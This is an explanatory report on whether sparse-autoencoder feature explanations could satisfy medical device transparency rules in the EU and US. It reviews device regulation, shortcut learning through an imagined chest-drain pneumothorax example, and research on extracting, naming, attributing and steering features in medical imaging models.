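# Would Feature-Level Explanations Satisfy Transparency Requirements for Medical Devices and Clinical AI?

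## Medical AI, its regulators and what transparency can mean

Medical AI is software that takes in patient data, such as an X-ray, a heart trace or blood results, and returns a finding, a measurement or a risk. Most recent products run on neural networks, which learn from labelled examples instead of following rules written by an engineer. A network can be accurate even when nobody, including its makers, can explain how it gets from the X-ray to the answer. Regulators in the United States and the European Union still require manufacturers to be transparent about these products and to keep collecting evidence about them after they go on sale.

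Researchers can now split a neural network's internal activity into thousands of patterns, called features, and name many of them, such as "chest drain" or "pleural effusion" (fluid around the lung). A manufacturer could show a radiologist which features contributed to a particular result. It could also count how often each feature appears each month, to detect changes in the patients or the scanners. Whether either practice would satisfy regulators depends a good deal on what they mean by transparency, a word people use for at least four different things.

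### When software is a medical device

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR), software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for diagnosing, monitoring, predicting or treating disease in people. The evidence of that intention is what the manufacturer writes on the label and in the instructions, sales material and clinical evaluation. The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), a committee of the member states, covers borderline cases in its *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2019), which it revised in June 2025. Software that searches medical images for findings to support a diagnosis can be a device, but a function that fetches records by matching their metadata is not. The harm a malfunction might do affects a device's risk class, but not whether the software counts as a device. The guidance is not binding, and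 only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the regulation means.

The answers depend on what the maker claims the software does and hardly at all on how it works, as the consultancy OpenRegulatory points out in *MDCG 2019-11* (2026), its guide to the same document. So a program that detects collapsed lungs is a device whether or not its makers understand how it works.

American law also starts from intended use, but in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 Congress removed certain decision support software from the definition of a device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains which software it considers exempt in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images, so software that reads X-rays is a device in both the United States and Europe.

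### Who decides

In the United States, the FDA reviews medical devices through one of three routes. In the usual one, the 510(k), a manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to a device already legally on the market. The De Novo route is for low- or moderate-risk devices that have no such equivalent. Premarket approval, the strictest route, is for high-risk devices and requires clinical evidence.

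The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries after its update of 4 September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). The latest decision on the list dates from 29 June. *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) reports that 1,553 of these devices came through the 510(k) route, 40 through De Novo and 21 through premarket approval. Radiology accounts for 1,230, or about 76%. Some of the radiology devices are scanners that use AI to produce images, but the AI typically interprets images. *How AI is used in FDA-authorized medical devices* (Singh, Bapna and colleagues, 2025) classified 1,016 authorisations and found that quantitative image analysis was the most common use.

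The FDA compiles its list of AI-enabled devices mainly by looking for AI-related terms in public summaries, and it warns in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* that the list is not comprehensive. It adds that the summaries leave out most of what a manufacturer may have submitted. A hospital buying a device may therefore be unable to look up much of what an FDA reviewer knows about it.

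In the EU, the manufacturer must first decide whether its software is a medical device, according to Fimea, the Finnish regulator. This almost always takes a case-by-case assessment. The manufacturer also works out the risk class. Under the MDR's Rule 11, software that informs diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa by default. It moves to IIb if a wrong decision could lead to serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention, and to III if it could lead to death or irreversible deterioration. From class IIa upwards, a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated, must assess the product before it can carry the CE mark needed for sale in the EU. National authorities then police products on the market. Rule 11 is stricter than the older rules, under which most stand-alone software was in class I, as the law firm Sidley (2019) observed before the change.

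According to Taylor Wessing, another law firm, an agreement between the EU institutions in May 2026 settled that AI-enabled devices fall under the high-risk regime of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, as well as under the MDR. The Act's duties for these devices do not apply yet and will start a year later than originally planned. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI in products that already have their own EU safety law, and Cooley lists medical devices among them.

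Medical devices' place in the high-risk regime may not be settled either. A separate proposal from the European Commission's health department would remove them from it unless the Commission later put them back, according to DQS's *The "Stop-the-Clock" Mechanism Takes Shape*. At the end of September, the TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing and certification companies, was still warning against this in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026). The European Parliament is due to vote on the MDR reform in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026).

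### A collapsed lung and a chest drain

Consider an imaginary model that reads chest X-rays and flags pneumothorax. A pneumothorax is a partial or complete collapse of the lung caused by air leaking into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors treat larger ones with a chest drain, a tube through the chest wall that lets the air out. Severe cases can be fatal, so in the EU the model would probably be in class IIb or III. Real products do this job, including AZmed's Rayvolve PTX-PE (short for pneumothorax and pleural effusion), which the FDA cleared in March 2025.

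The imaginary model learned from a hospital's archive of X-rays that radiologists had already labelled. Hospitals X-ray pneumothorax patients again after putting in a drain, to check that the lung is re-expanding, so a large share of the archive's pneumothorax images also show a drain. The drain appears as a crisp white line, while the edge of a collapsed lung can be so faint that a tired radiologist misses it. Training favours any cue that predicts the label, and the drain predicts it very well. A cue that goes along with the disease in the training data without being the disease is called a shortcut.

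Suppose, for example, the manufacturer tests the model on 1,000 X-rays with a pneumothorax, 800 of which also show a drain in place. The model finds 95% of the cases with a drain and 60% of the 200 without one. It finds 880 cases in total, so the manufacturer reports a sensitivity (the share of true cases that a test finds) of 88%. But an alert matters most for untreated patients, and for them the sensitivity is 60%. The model will also tend to raise false alarms for patients whose lung has recovered but whose drain is still in.

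An ordinary test would have exposed all this if someone had split the results by whether a drain was present. But someone would have had to think of the drain first, and much of the appeal of looking inside models is that it could reveal shortcuts nobody thought of.

The harm from a missed case depends on how much the radiologist trusts the model. One who treats it as a second opinion may find the collapsed lung anyway, while one who has come to rely on it may only glance at an X-ray it didn't flag. Researchers call this automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong. It makes the effect of explanations hard to predict, because an explanation might prompt the radiologist to check the X-ray or might remove a doubt that would have led them to check.

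### Why a trained network is hard to inspect

In a neural network for chest X-rays, each image enters as a grid of brightness values. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored weights, adds up the results and passes a new list of numbers to the next layer, until the last layer produces a single score, such as 0.91 for pneumothorax. Training adjusts the weights, often many millions of them, until the scores agree with the labels. The network's owner can print every weight and every activation (the list of numbers that one layer computes for one input), but these are hard to interpret because nothing in the list or the code indicates what each number represents.

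Most neurons, meaning positions in that list, stand for more than one thing, which makes the list harder to interpret. Khosravi, a radiologist in training, explains in *Beyond Explainability* that a network has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it stores them as overlapping combinations. One neuron in a chest X-ray model might respond to both pneumothorax and pleural effusion, or mix anatomy with the patient's demographics.

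For years the usual remedy was the saliency map, a heat map over the image that marks the pixels that supposedly influenced the output. Khosravi rightly criticizes these maps, since researchers have found that they can look just as convincing for a network with random weights. Even a map that marks the right place doesn't show why that place mattered to the model. This is a serious gap for the pneumothorax model because the drain sits in the same space where the air collects, so a bright patch there could equally mean that the model detects collapsed lungs or that it detects tubing. A newer approach uses sparse autoencoders, second networks that rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features out of thousands. Researchers hope that "drain" and "collapsed lung" will appear as separate features.

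### Four things called transparency

A hospital that asked for a transparent pneumothorax detector could receive any one of these and still feel short-changed.

| Kind of transparency | What it would be for the pneumothorax model | Who mostly wants it |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure about the product | Where the training X-rays came from, how accurate the model was and on which patients, when not to use it | Regulatory reviewers, clinicians, patients |
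| Explanation of one output | Why this X-ray scored 0.91 | The clinician at the screen, the patient concerned |
| Understanding of the mechanism | What the network computes in general, and whether drains enter into it | The manufacturer's engineers, some reviewers |
| Traceability through records | Which version of the model ran on which image, with what score, and who saw it | The manufacturer and the authorities after an incident |

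Disclosure does not require understanding how the network works. The manufacturer could print both the 95% and the 60% in its labelling (the instructions and warnings that legally accompany a device), and clinicians would then know not to rely on the model for untreated patients. Patients also have an interest in disclosure, starting with being told that a model helped read their X-ray.

An explanation of a single output is for someone who has to make a decision within minutes. The radiologist wants to know whether to believe a particular flag. The patient may want to know, in ordinary words, why a doctor proposes to put a tube in their chest, and a list of feature names would probably not explain that.

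Understanding the mechanism is more ambitious. Khosravi illustrates it with an experiment by the AI company Anthropic on a language model. The researchers described a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and pain under the ribs on the right, and the model suggested asking about visual disturbances. They traced this to an internal feature for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. When they suppressed that feature, the model instead suggested asking about appetite, which fits a disorder of the bile ducts. This is much better evidence than a heat map, because the researchers changed the supposed cause and the output changed with it. However, it is a single case in a general language model, and Mesko found no FDA-authorised device that runs on one. A manufacturer's engineers would want this kind of knowledge for debugging. A reviewer might also want it, to look for shortcuts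 that no test covered, but manufacturers have commercial reasons not to disclose a full account of their products.

Traceability is possibly the most useful of the four once something has gone wrong. If a patient dies of a pneumothorax that the model did not flag, investigators need to know which version was running, what score it gave and whether anyone opened the result. They could learn all of this from a perfect log, but not why the score was low.

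A feature-level explanation lists which named features were active for one output and how much each contributed. Its credibility depends on claims about the model's mechanism. It is not disclosure about the product, but it could lead to better disclosure. For example, a manufacturer that discovers that a "chest drain" feature is often active can rerun its tests with and without drains and publish both figures. Feature monitoring, or tracking how often and how strongly features activate while a device is in use, would add a new kind of entry to the records.

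### Where opinion divides

People who work on medical AI disagree about which kind of transparency to insist on. Some argue that features are the best explanations available so far and that clinicians and regulators should see them.

Others want regulators to test the outputs instead, much as they do for drugs whose workings nobody fully understands. That would be a large change from current practice. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked at the 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by December 2025, and could link only 34 to a registered prospective trial and only three to a study of outcomes such as death or readmission.

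A third camp would build models whose reasoning people can follow without a separate method to explain it.

These camps disagree on four questions. The first is whether a legal duty to be transparent includes a duty to explain outputs, or only to disclose facts about the product. The second is whether explanations are faithful, meaning that a display reading "collapsed lung" shows what drove the score and not just something that was active at the time. The third is whether clinicians who see explanations make better decisions. The fourth is whether monitoring features in a working hospital would reveal a failing model sooner than checking its answers.

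## How sparse features are extracted from a medical model and named

A feature-level explanation draws on a list of features that nobody specified in advance. Researchers get the list by training a sparse autoencoder on the activations of a finished medical model, which they leave unchanged. *An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features* (Abdulaal, Fry and colleagues, 2024) gave an early demonstration on chest X-rays with a system called SAE-Rad. Most later medical work follows the same steps with other models and other ways of naming the features.

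### Training the autoencoder

An engineer picks one layer of the medical model, runs many images through the model, and stores the layer's activation x for each one. For SAE-Rad, the images were 239,931 chest X-rays and the model was Rad-DINO, an image encoder (a network that turns an image into a list of numbers for other software to use). The activation for each X-ray was a list of 768 numbers.

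The autoencoder has two halves. Its encoder turns x into a list f with one entry for each feature:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

W_enc is a grid of weights, b_enc is a list of offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, so a feature is either off or on to some positive degree. The decoder then tries to rebuild x. It multiplies each feature's strength fᵢ by that feature's direction dᵢ (a list as long as x), adds up the results and adds a constant list, b_dec. The rebuilt version, x̂, never matches exactly. If ε stands for the difference, then

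x = Σ fᵢ dᵢ + b_dec + ε

Ordinary autoencoders compress their input, while sparse ones expand it, as *Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* explains for a medical readership. SAE-Rad had 49,152 features for its 768 numbers. With that many directions available, the network could rebuild x in countless ways, most of them using a little of everything. The training therefore puts a price on using features:

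loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second adds up the strengths of all the features, and λ sets how heavily that sum counts toward the loss. Training adjusts both halves of the autoencoder to minimize the loss, averaged over all the stored activations. Nothing in the loss refers to medicine, and no label identifies a chest drain. But if drains appear in many X-rays and shift the activation in much the same way each time, the hope is that training will give them their own feature, because doing so lowers the loss with little added penalty.

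This basic version is still in use, though it has known defects. *SCALE* (2026), which looks for concepts in cancer slides, applies it to lists of 1,536 numbers and gets 12,288 features. One defect is that training can reduce the penalty by making every fᵢ tiny and every dᵢ long, so engineers either fix the length of the directions or include it in the penalty. The penalty also applies to every unit of strength, which makes the autoencoder systematically underestimate how strong the features are. This shrinkage is harder to remove. Abdulaal and colleagues addressed it by splitting the encoder into one part that detects whether a feature is on and another that estimates its strength, and applying the penalty only to the first.

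A TopK autoencoder instead drops the penalty, keeps the k largest entries of f and sets the rest to zero. Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, combined a variant of TopK with a nested design called Matryoshka. A small group of features is trained to rebuild x on its own, then a larger group that includes the first, and so on. This should push broad concepts to the front of the list and finer ones to the back. They applied it to MAIRA-2, a model that drafts the findings section of a chest X-ray report. MAIRA-2 computes a separate activation for each token (a word fragment or a piece of an image), so they had 34.7 million activations to train on, each with 4,096 numbers. They used 16,384 features, with 256 active on average.

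Choices like these affect which features exist, so two competent engineers could easily end up with different lists of features for the same device. In *CytoSAE*, Dasdelen, Lim and colleagues (2025) trained an autoencoder on 41,906 images of single blood cells and found about 2,900 features with high average strength. When they made λ ten times larger, about 130 were left. More than half of the features in their preferred version never activated. Abdulaal and colleagues got worse reports from an autoencoder twice the size of their best one, so a larger autoencoder isn't reliably better either.

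### What a good reconstruction proves

The usual measure of an autoencoder is R², the share of the variation in x that the rebuilt version reproduces. Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, measured it on 909,873 slices from 1,844 CT and MRI scans. R² reached 0.941 for BiomedParse, an image model that specialises in biomedical images, and 0.841 for DINOv3, a general-purpose image model.

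They also ran BiomedParse with random weights, so it had learned nothing, and R² still reached 0.915. The random and trained networks differed clearly only when their features were used to identify the anatomy in a slice. The random network's features had an AUC between 0.61 and 0.65, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At their best settings, the trained networks' features kept more than 90% of the full activations' AUC of about 0.91. A manufacturer who quotes a high R² has shown that the autoencoder copies activations well, but has given very little evidence that its features mean anything.

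With only ten features per model, Wesp and colleagues recovered 87.8% of the full AUC for BiomedParse and 82.4% for DINOv3. These percentages slightly flatter the result, because 87.8% of BiomedParse's 0.907 is about 0.80, and guessing already gets 0.5. Still, a person could read ten features. The bigger limitation is that the dataset contains only normal anatomy. The features concern organs, imaging planes and scan type, and the study doesn't show whether disease would separate as neatly.

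### Giving a feature a name

At this point a feature has only a number, such as 216. To name it, researchers collect the images that activate it most strongly and look for what they have in common.

An expert can examine the features. Dasdelen and colleagues asked a specialist in blood cells with about 15 years of experience to review 50 features, and the specialist recognised meaningful cell structures among them. In a blinded test of *Histoscope*, a tool for inspecting features from models of tissue slides, two pathologists judged that 82% of the feature panels showed a single concept, including all 50 that the tool had labelled that way. But expert time is expensive and there can be tens of thousands of features to review, so most researchers use a language model instead.

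Abdulaal and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the radiologists' reports for the images that most strongly activated each feature and asked it to describe the feature, which produced names such as "right-sided pleural effusion" and "pacemaker". To test the names, they had a language model write a report on each new X-ray using only the names of its active features. These SAE-Rad reports scored 34.3 on a measure covering 14 common findings, compared with 22.5 for CheXagent, a model trained on over a million X-rays, and 41.6 for MAIRA-2. A radiologist reviewed sentences from 30 reports and found clinically significant errors in SAE-Rad's about half as often as in the others. These results would be hard to achieve if most of the names were wrong.

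However, naming features from reports can miss shortcuts, because a name can only come from something a radiologist wrote down, and a shortcut is often something no radiologist would mention. If a feature responds to the style of text that one hospital prints on its images, the language model will name it after whatever disease those patients happened to share. This problem is probably not rare. In *Glyph*, Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026) extracted features from abdominal CT scans and found that radiologists had not consistently documented nearly half of the imaging features that predicted later disease.

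In *MedConcept*, Haque, Sultan and colleagues (2026) named features without using example images. Their model places images and text in the same space, so they compared each feature's direction with the directions of terms from a medical dictionary and used the closest term as the name. Every feature gets a name this way, even if the closest term is a poor match. They then had another model check the 25 strongest concepts for each scan against the radiologist's report. The report supported a median of 30–35% of the concepts on one collection of CT scans and fewer than 10% on another. Haque and colleagues rightly point out that reports leave a lot out, so an unsupported concept may still be in the image. But this also means the check can't establish that a name is right.

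### How many names hold up

A better check is to test whether the name predicts when the feature activates. Bouzid and colleagues had GPT-4o describe each MAIRA-2 feature from 50 examples. A language model then used only the description to predict which of 200 new examples activated the feature. The researchers scored these predictions with F1, which combines precision (the share of predicted activations that were real) and recall (the share of real activations that the model predicted). They treat 0.5 as chance level.

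Only 288 of the 16,384 features, or 1.8%, scored above 0.75, and 46% scored below 0.5. One of the best, at 0.96, was "Descriptions of findings related to chest tube placement or removal", which is close to what the imaginary pneumothorax detector would need. Many of the worst had names so general that they would fit almost any report. The naming method may explain some of the low scores. The researchers doubted that GPT-4o could interpret X-rays, so they gave it only text, and a feature that tracked something purely visual had little chance of getting an accurate name. Bouzid and colleagues also scored nearly every feature, whereas most researchers report on a selection, so their low figure may be more representative.

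Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025), in *MedSAE*, trained an autoencoder with 8,192 features on MedCLIP, which links chest X-rays with text. They then asked MedGemma, a medical model from Google that can view the X-rays, to name features and pick out matching images. They list 21 distinct names with an accuracy above 70%, where guessing would get 50%. The same procedure on MedCLIP's raw activations gave only two, so the autoencoder helped, though 21 is still a small number. One of the 21 names is "Severe right-sided pneumothorax with significant subcutaneous emphysema and multiple lines/tubes in place", where subcutaneous emphysema means air trapped under the skin. If that name is accurate, the feature combines the disease with its treatment, and a radiologist could not tell from a display based on it which of the two the model had detected.

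Wesp and colleagues got better results from an easier test. In a separate run, the model that had written the descriptions was given a feature's images and chose among five descriptions, only one of which was written for that feature. It chose the correct description for 83 of 100 DINOv3 features and 70 of 100 BiomedParse features, compared with the 20 expected from guessing. But the test used only the 100 most consistent features from each of DINOv3 and BiomedParse, out of thousands.

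Another weakness of most of these tests is that researchers choose and check names on images where the feature is strong. Bouzid and colleagues, for instance, took their positive test examples from the top fifth of activations. When a device analyzes an ordinary X-ray, many of the active features will be weak, and a name that fits the strongest examples may not fit the weak ones.

### Splitting one score into features

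Even if the features are named correctly, showing a radiologist which ones were active would not by itself explain a score, because a model can represent something without using it. Sometimes a feature's contribution to the score is easy to calculate.

Many medical classifiers end with a linear head, a final step that multiplies each number in x by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant c. With w for the list of weights and w·x for the multiplying and adding, the head computes

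logit = w·x + c

The logit is a raw score that a fixed S-shaped curve turns into a probability. Zero becomes 0.5, and higher logits give higher probabilities. Replacing x with the autoencoder's version of it and multiplying out gives

logit = Σ fᵢ (w·dᵢ) + w·b_dec + c + w·ε

A feature's contribution is therefore its strength on this X-ray, fᵢ, times the head's weight on its direction, w·dᵢ. The weight is the same for every patient, so an engineer can calculate it once, before any patient arrives, and see that chest drains raise the head's score for a collapsed lung.

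The sum below is for one X-ray, using the imaginary pneumothorax detector and invented numbers. The pleural line is the visible edge of the collapsed lung.

| Part of the sum | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Pleural line | strength 0.8 × weight 1.5 | +1.2 |
| Chest drain | strength 2.0 × weight 1.1 | +2.2 |
| All other features | | −0.9 |
| Biases | w·b_dec + c | −1.0 |
| Unexplained remainder | w·ε | +0.3 |
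| **Total (logit)** | | **1.8** |

A logit of 1.8 is a probability of 0.86. Without the 2.2 from the drain, the logit falls to −0.4 and the probability to 0.40. If the device raises an alert at 0.5, this patient's alert depended on the drain. The model also detected the collapsed lung, but that evidence wasn't enough to trigger the alert by itself. A radiologist seeing this breakdown would have good reason to look at the lung edge again.

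The 0.40 is the score the head would output for the same activation minus one feature. An X-ray of the same patient without a drain might score differently, because it might also differ in other ways that affect the model's output.

### The unexplained remainder

The last term, w·ε, is the part of the score that comes from what the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. Its 0.3 affects the probability as much as 0.3 from a named feature would, but its source is unidentified. It might come from a sign of disease that has no feature of its own, from another shortcut, or from the drain. If shrinkage has made the drain feature too weak and the whole 0.3 comes from the drain, the drain contributed 2.5 in total, and the probability without it would be 0.33.

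A good reconstruction can still leave a large remainder. Renzulli and colleagues' autoencoder explained 98% of the variance. Variance scales with the square of length, so an error with the other 2% is typically about 14% as long as the variation being reconstructed. If the error points the same way as w, its full length counts towards the score. *PSF-Med* (2026) reports the best figure among the medical studies. Its autoencoder, on a middle layer of MedGemma, left 0.54% of the variance unexplained with about 77 features active per token, which still corresponds to about 7% of the length.

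A manufacturer can calculate the remainder, w·ε, exactly for every X-ray, so it has little excuse for leaving that value off the display. If the remainder is large compared with the distance to the alert threshold, the named features are not enough to explain why the alert went off.

The feature contributions and the remainder always add up to the score, because the remainder includes whatever the features miss. This is true of any autoencoder, even a useless one with random directions. The sum shows how the score divides among the features, but separate evidence is needed to show that feature 216 represents a chest drain.

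### When more layers follow

The formula works only if the head acts directly on x. Engineers often train the autoencoder on an earlier layer, so the rest of the network, g, comes between the features and the score. The logit is then g(x), and there is no longer a single list of weights w.

One replacement is the gradient, ∇g(x), which gives the slope of the score in every direction at this activation. Feature i's contribution is roughly fᵢ (∇g(x)·dᵢ). The slope differs from patient to patient, and the contributions usually no longer add up to the logit. Where the score has levelled off, the gradient can also understate a feature's importance, because a feature that was decisive in bringing the score to that level may have a slope near zero.

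The alternative is to remove the feature, run the remaining layers again and see what happens:

effect of feature i = g(x) − g(x − fᵢ dᵢ)

Ablation removes a feature and measures how the output changes. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, note that attribution methods in general, like ablation, compare a model's output on an input with its output on altered versions of that input, and differ mainly in how they alter it. Ablation correctly measures the effect of one change, but the effects measured for separate features may not reveal their combined effect. For example, if a later layer responds equally to a drain, a pleural line or both, removing either one alone when both are present changes nothing. A display built on single ablations would then list both as irrelevant.

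The remainder, ε, also complicates removing a feature. The obvious method is to set the feature to zero and feed the decoder's output to the next layer, but that output omits ε. In the pneumothorax example, this would take the logit from 1.8 to −0.7 instead of −0.4, and an engineer would overestimate the drain's effect by 0.3. Nooralahzadeh, Gundersen and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors*, avoid this by running the decoder twice, with and without the edit, and applying only the difference to the original activation. They had first tried blending in the decoder's output, but the generated reports got sharply worse once it made up a quarter of the mixture, so the remainder clearly mattered for their models.

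### What happens when researchers intervene

Ablation and steering are also the strongest tests of whether a feature's name is correct. In steering, the researcher turns a feature up or down by adding a multiple of dᵢ to the activation. If "pacemaker" is the correct name, turning the feature up should add a pacemaker to the output and change nothing else.

Abdulaal and colleagues tested feature names by training an image generator to draw an X-ray from Rad-DINO's activation, then adding and removing a pacemaker feature. The pacemaker appeared and disappeared in the generated X-ray, and a feature for an enlarged heart also behaved as its name predicted. However, these are two features out of thousands, and the test shows what information the activation holds but involves no diagnosis.

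Bouzid and colleagues tested steering on a larger scale, with poor results. They steered MAIRA-2 with a selection of its most interpretable features on 7,906 X-ray studies and used a language model to assess how the reports changed. Even with the best feature, only 11.3% of reports changed solely in the intended way. Across all the features, about 35% of reports didn't change at all. With the pleural effusion feature, 27.4% changed both in the intended way and in other ways. Some side effects would be alarming in a hospital. In one case, turning up a feature named for notifying doctors of findings by telephone added a pneumothorax to the report.

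Inaccurate names may not fully explain the failures. Bouzid and colleagues pushed every token by the same amount, which is crude. Adding an effusion to a report that already mentions one should also change nothing. They also suggest that the features may not be cleanly separated, or that the model may not represent some concepts as directions.

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues chose features by their effect instead of their name. They took three models that write chest X-ray reports, switched off candidate features one at a time and counted the errors with an automatic scorer. Then they suppressed the features that seemed to cause errors and doubled those that seemed to prevent them. For RadVLM, their main model, missed findings fell by 654 across 3,314 test X-rays, but false findings rose by 1,112. Total significant errors rose by 635, even though the overall quality score improved, because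 that score gives extra credit for recovering a missed finding. Of the 500 features they examined in one layer, 80 increased false findings while reducing missed ones. The features affect what the model writes, but a simple label like "good" or "harmful" doesn't describe how.

Single features may also matter less than the invented example suggests. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports ablations in an aircraft photo classifier. Suppressing one selected feature across the whole image lowered the logit by 0.098 on average, and suppressing it only where it was strongest lowered it by 0.007. The invented example's 2.2 for a chest drain is much larger. That could be realistic for a cue as obvious as a drain, but a real model might well spread the evidence over many features.

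### Drain features in a real classifier

Fel and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire have come closest to building the imaginary detector. They trained a linear head on Rad-DINO to detect pneumothorax, using 1,152 X-rays in which every patient with a collapsed lung had a drain and no other patient did. The head averaged the activations from all parts of the image. The formula for splitting a score still works, because the feature strengths can be averaged in the same way.

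The researchers trained a TopK autoencoder with 12,288 features and kept the 120 that best separated the two groups of patients. A language model, given no labels for drains, then described each feature and rated how likely it was to mark a tube, drain, catheter or line. It rated 24 features at least 8 out of 10. Feature 216 marked a drain running obliquely across the lung, and others marked drains at different positions and angles. When the researchers asked more generally for cues that are not evidence of pneumothorax, the model also picked out heart monitor leads and text printed at the edge of the image.

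So the single row for "chest drain" in the table above would be more like two dozen rows, each with a small contribution. Someone would have to decide which features to group together, and the 2.2 would depend on that decision. When Fel and colleagues retrained the head to ignore the drain, blocking eight directions worked better than blocking one, which is further evidence that the model represents the drain with more than one direction.

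Features can sometimes be extracted without an autoencoder. For each of 18 chest findings, *Sparse Concept Channels in Frozen 3D CT Vision Encoders* (2026) picks out the ten raw numbers in a CT model's activation that best indicate it. Using only those ten gave an average AUC of 0.798, compared with 0.793 using all 1,152. A manufacturer that has labels for the findings it cares about could perhaps use this method alone. But the method needs a label for every concept, so it can't reveal a shortcut that nobody thought of.

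### From single images to patients and hospitals

Features can also summarise a patient. Dasdelen and colleagues counted how often each feature appeared across a patient's blood cells and called the result a barcode. A simple classifier using only these barcodes sorted 189 people into four genetic types of acute myeloid leukaemia and a healthy group, with an F1 of 0.83, about as good as an earlier deep learning system. They then asked experts whether the 50 features most typical of each of two types were recognisable signs of that type. The experts agreed for 32 of the 50 in one type and for only 10 in the other. The remaining features may be signs that specialists haven't learned to see or differences in how the laboratories prepared the slides, and either would help the classifier.

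Holland and colleagues' study is the largest of this kind, with 41,628 patients. They trained autoencoders on CT scans, radiology reports and laboratory results from one site and got 4,285 features, of which 397 predicted at least one later disease. Tubes and drains came out as separate concepts here too. They then applied the autoencoders, without retraining, to patients elsewhere. Of 4,463 links between a feature and a disease, 74.3% held up at a second site. At a third site, in another state, 54.7% of the links from scans and reports held up. A manufacturer that wanted to monitor features across many hospitals would need such links to hold up across sites, and it isn't clear that just over half is enough.

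Features do not carry over directly from one model to another. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues had to train new autoencoders for each of their three models. They found that features that improved reports had similar effects in all three, while features linked to errors were much more specific to each model. Earlier pathology studies looked at one model at a time, according to *A gene informed benchmark for BioScoring of pathology foundation models* (2026). A company that retrains its device should therefore expect to extract and name the features again, and feature 216 may have no exact match in the new model.

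None of these studies examined a device on the market or tracked features in a working hospital as scanners and patients changed. None gave clinicians feature-level explanations and measured whether the explanations improved diagnosis. The radiologist who reviewed SAE-Rad's output was correcting reports, not diagnosing patients. Fel and colleagues could have split real pneumothorax scores into named features and a remainder, but they used the features to retrain the classifier instead. It is still unknown how much of a real alert the named features would account for.

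## The case for explaining medical AI by its features

Supporters of feature-level explanations argue that medical models have had serious faults that their test scores did not reveal, and that a doctor who sees even a partial list of what drove an output is more likely to notice such a fault. This argument does not require the features to account for every alert. In *Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Metzger and colleagues at Mount Sinai and Brown University make the argument for language models, and most of it also applies to models that read images.

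### From test accuracy to named features

A medical AI model can score well on a test without being able to detect the disease, because it can rely on shortcuts. If the test images come from the same hospitals as the training images, a cue that predicts the label in one set will also predict it in the other.

A doctor could recognise many shortcuts immediately if told what the model was using. Any radiologist knows that a chest drain is a treatment, but can't tell from a score of 0.91 that the model relied on one. Metzger and colleagues imagine a language model that recommends an unsafe drug. An allergy recorded in the chart may have had no effect on the answer, or the training data may have linked the drug to something irrelevant. The recommendation would look the same in both cases, but the developer would need a different fix for each.

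Heat maps can't fill this gap because they don't show which feature of a highlighted area the model is responding to. In Khosravi's example, a heat map highlights a hip joint, but the model might be responding to the width of the joint space, the shape of the femoral head or how much of the head the socket covers. A language model can write out its reasoning, but Metzger and colleagues consider such explanations unreliable because the model may produce whichever one best fits its answer.

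A named feature would at least identify a property, such as "narrowed joint space", and an engineer could switch the feature off to check whether the output changes. Metzger and colleagues compare this with medical education, where teachers assess how a student worked through a case as well as the final diagnosis. They would like benchmarks that assess models the same way.

Metzger and colleagues' main example is a hypothetical patient with acute heart failure. The features behind the model's answer include "interstitial edema" (fluid in the lung tissue), "cardiomegaly on chest x-ray" (an enlarged heart) and "Xarelto". The first two are reasonable evidence. Xarelto is a blood thinner, and a prescription reflects an earlier doctor's conclusion, so the model could easily be using it as a shortcut. They don't mention this, but it illustrates their argument well, because a doctor reading the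 list could question that item without knowing anything about neural networks.

Metzger and colleagues also concede that features can suggest how a model might fail but can't establish that a recommendation is correct or safe, so they describe sparse autoencoders as tools for auditing, not clinical validation. They acknowledge that each autoencoder covers only one layer, and that even a series of them would not faithfully reconstruct the model's reasoning. Naming features is also subjective. One physician might label a feature that activates on "chest pain", "ST segment" and "troponin" as "myocardial infarction", while another might label it "unstable angina". They recommend keeping every reviewer's label and reporting how often reviewers agree, which would be a clear improvement on publishing a single name.

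### The ethical and legal case

Calls for explainable medical AI predate sparse autoencoders. Amann, Blasimme and colleagues argued in *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* (2020) that clinical decision support without explanations threatens the core values of medicine. One of their concerns is consent. A patient who learns afterwards that a recommendation came from an opaque system may reasonably ask for the reasons, and the doctor will be unable to give them. A model may also be optimized for a goal the patient doesn't share, such as longer survival when the patient cares more about reducing suffering.

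Amann and colleagues' argument about harm is probably the most relevant to features. They argue that doctors' long use of treatments that work for unknown reasons doesn't always justify using an accurate but opaque model, because ignorance is excusable only when nobody can do better. Once researchers can identify even the main factors behind an output, a developer who withholds them is knowingly making it harder for doctors to catch mistakes. If this is right, each improvement in interpretability strengthens the duty to explain. But the argument assumes that the explanations are accurate enough to help, and a misleading one could make mistakes harder to catch.

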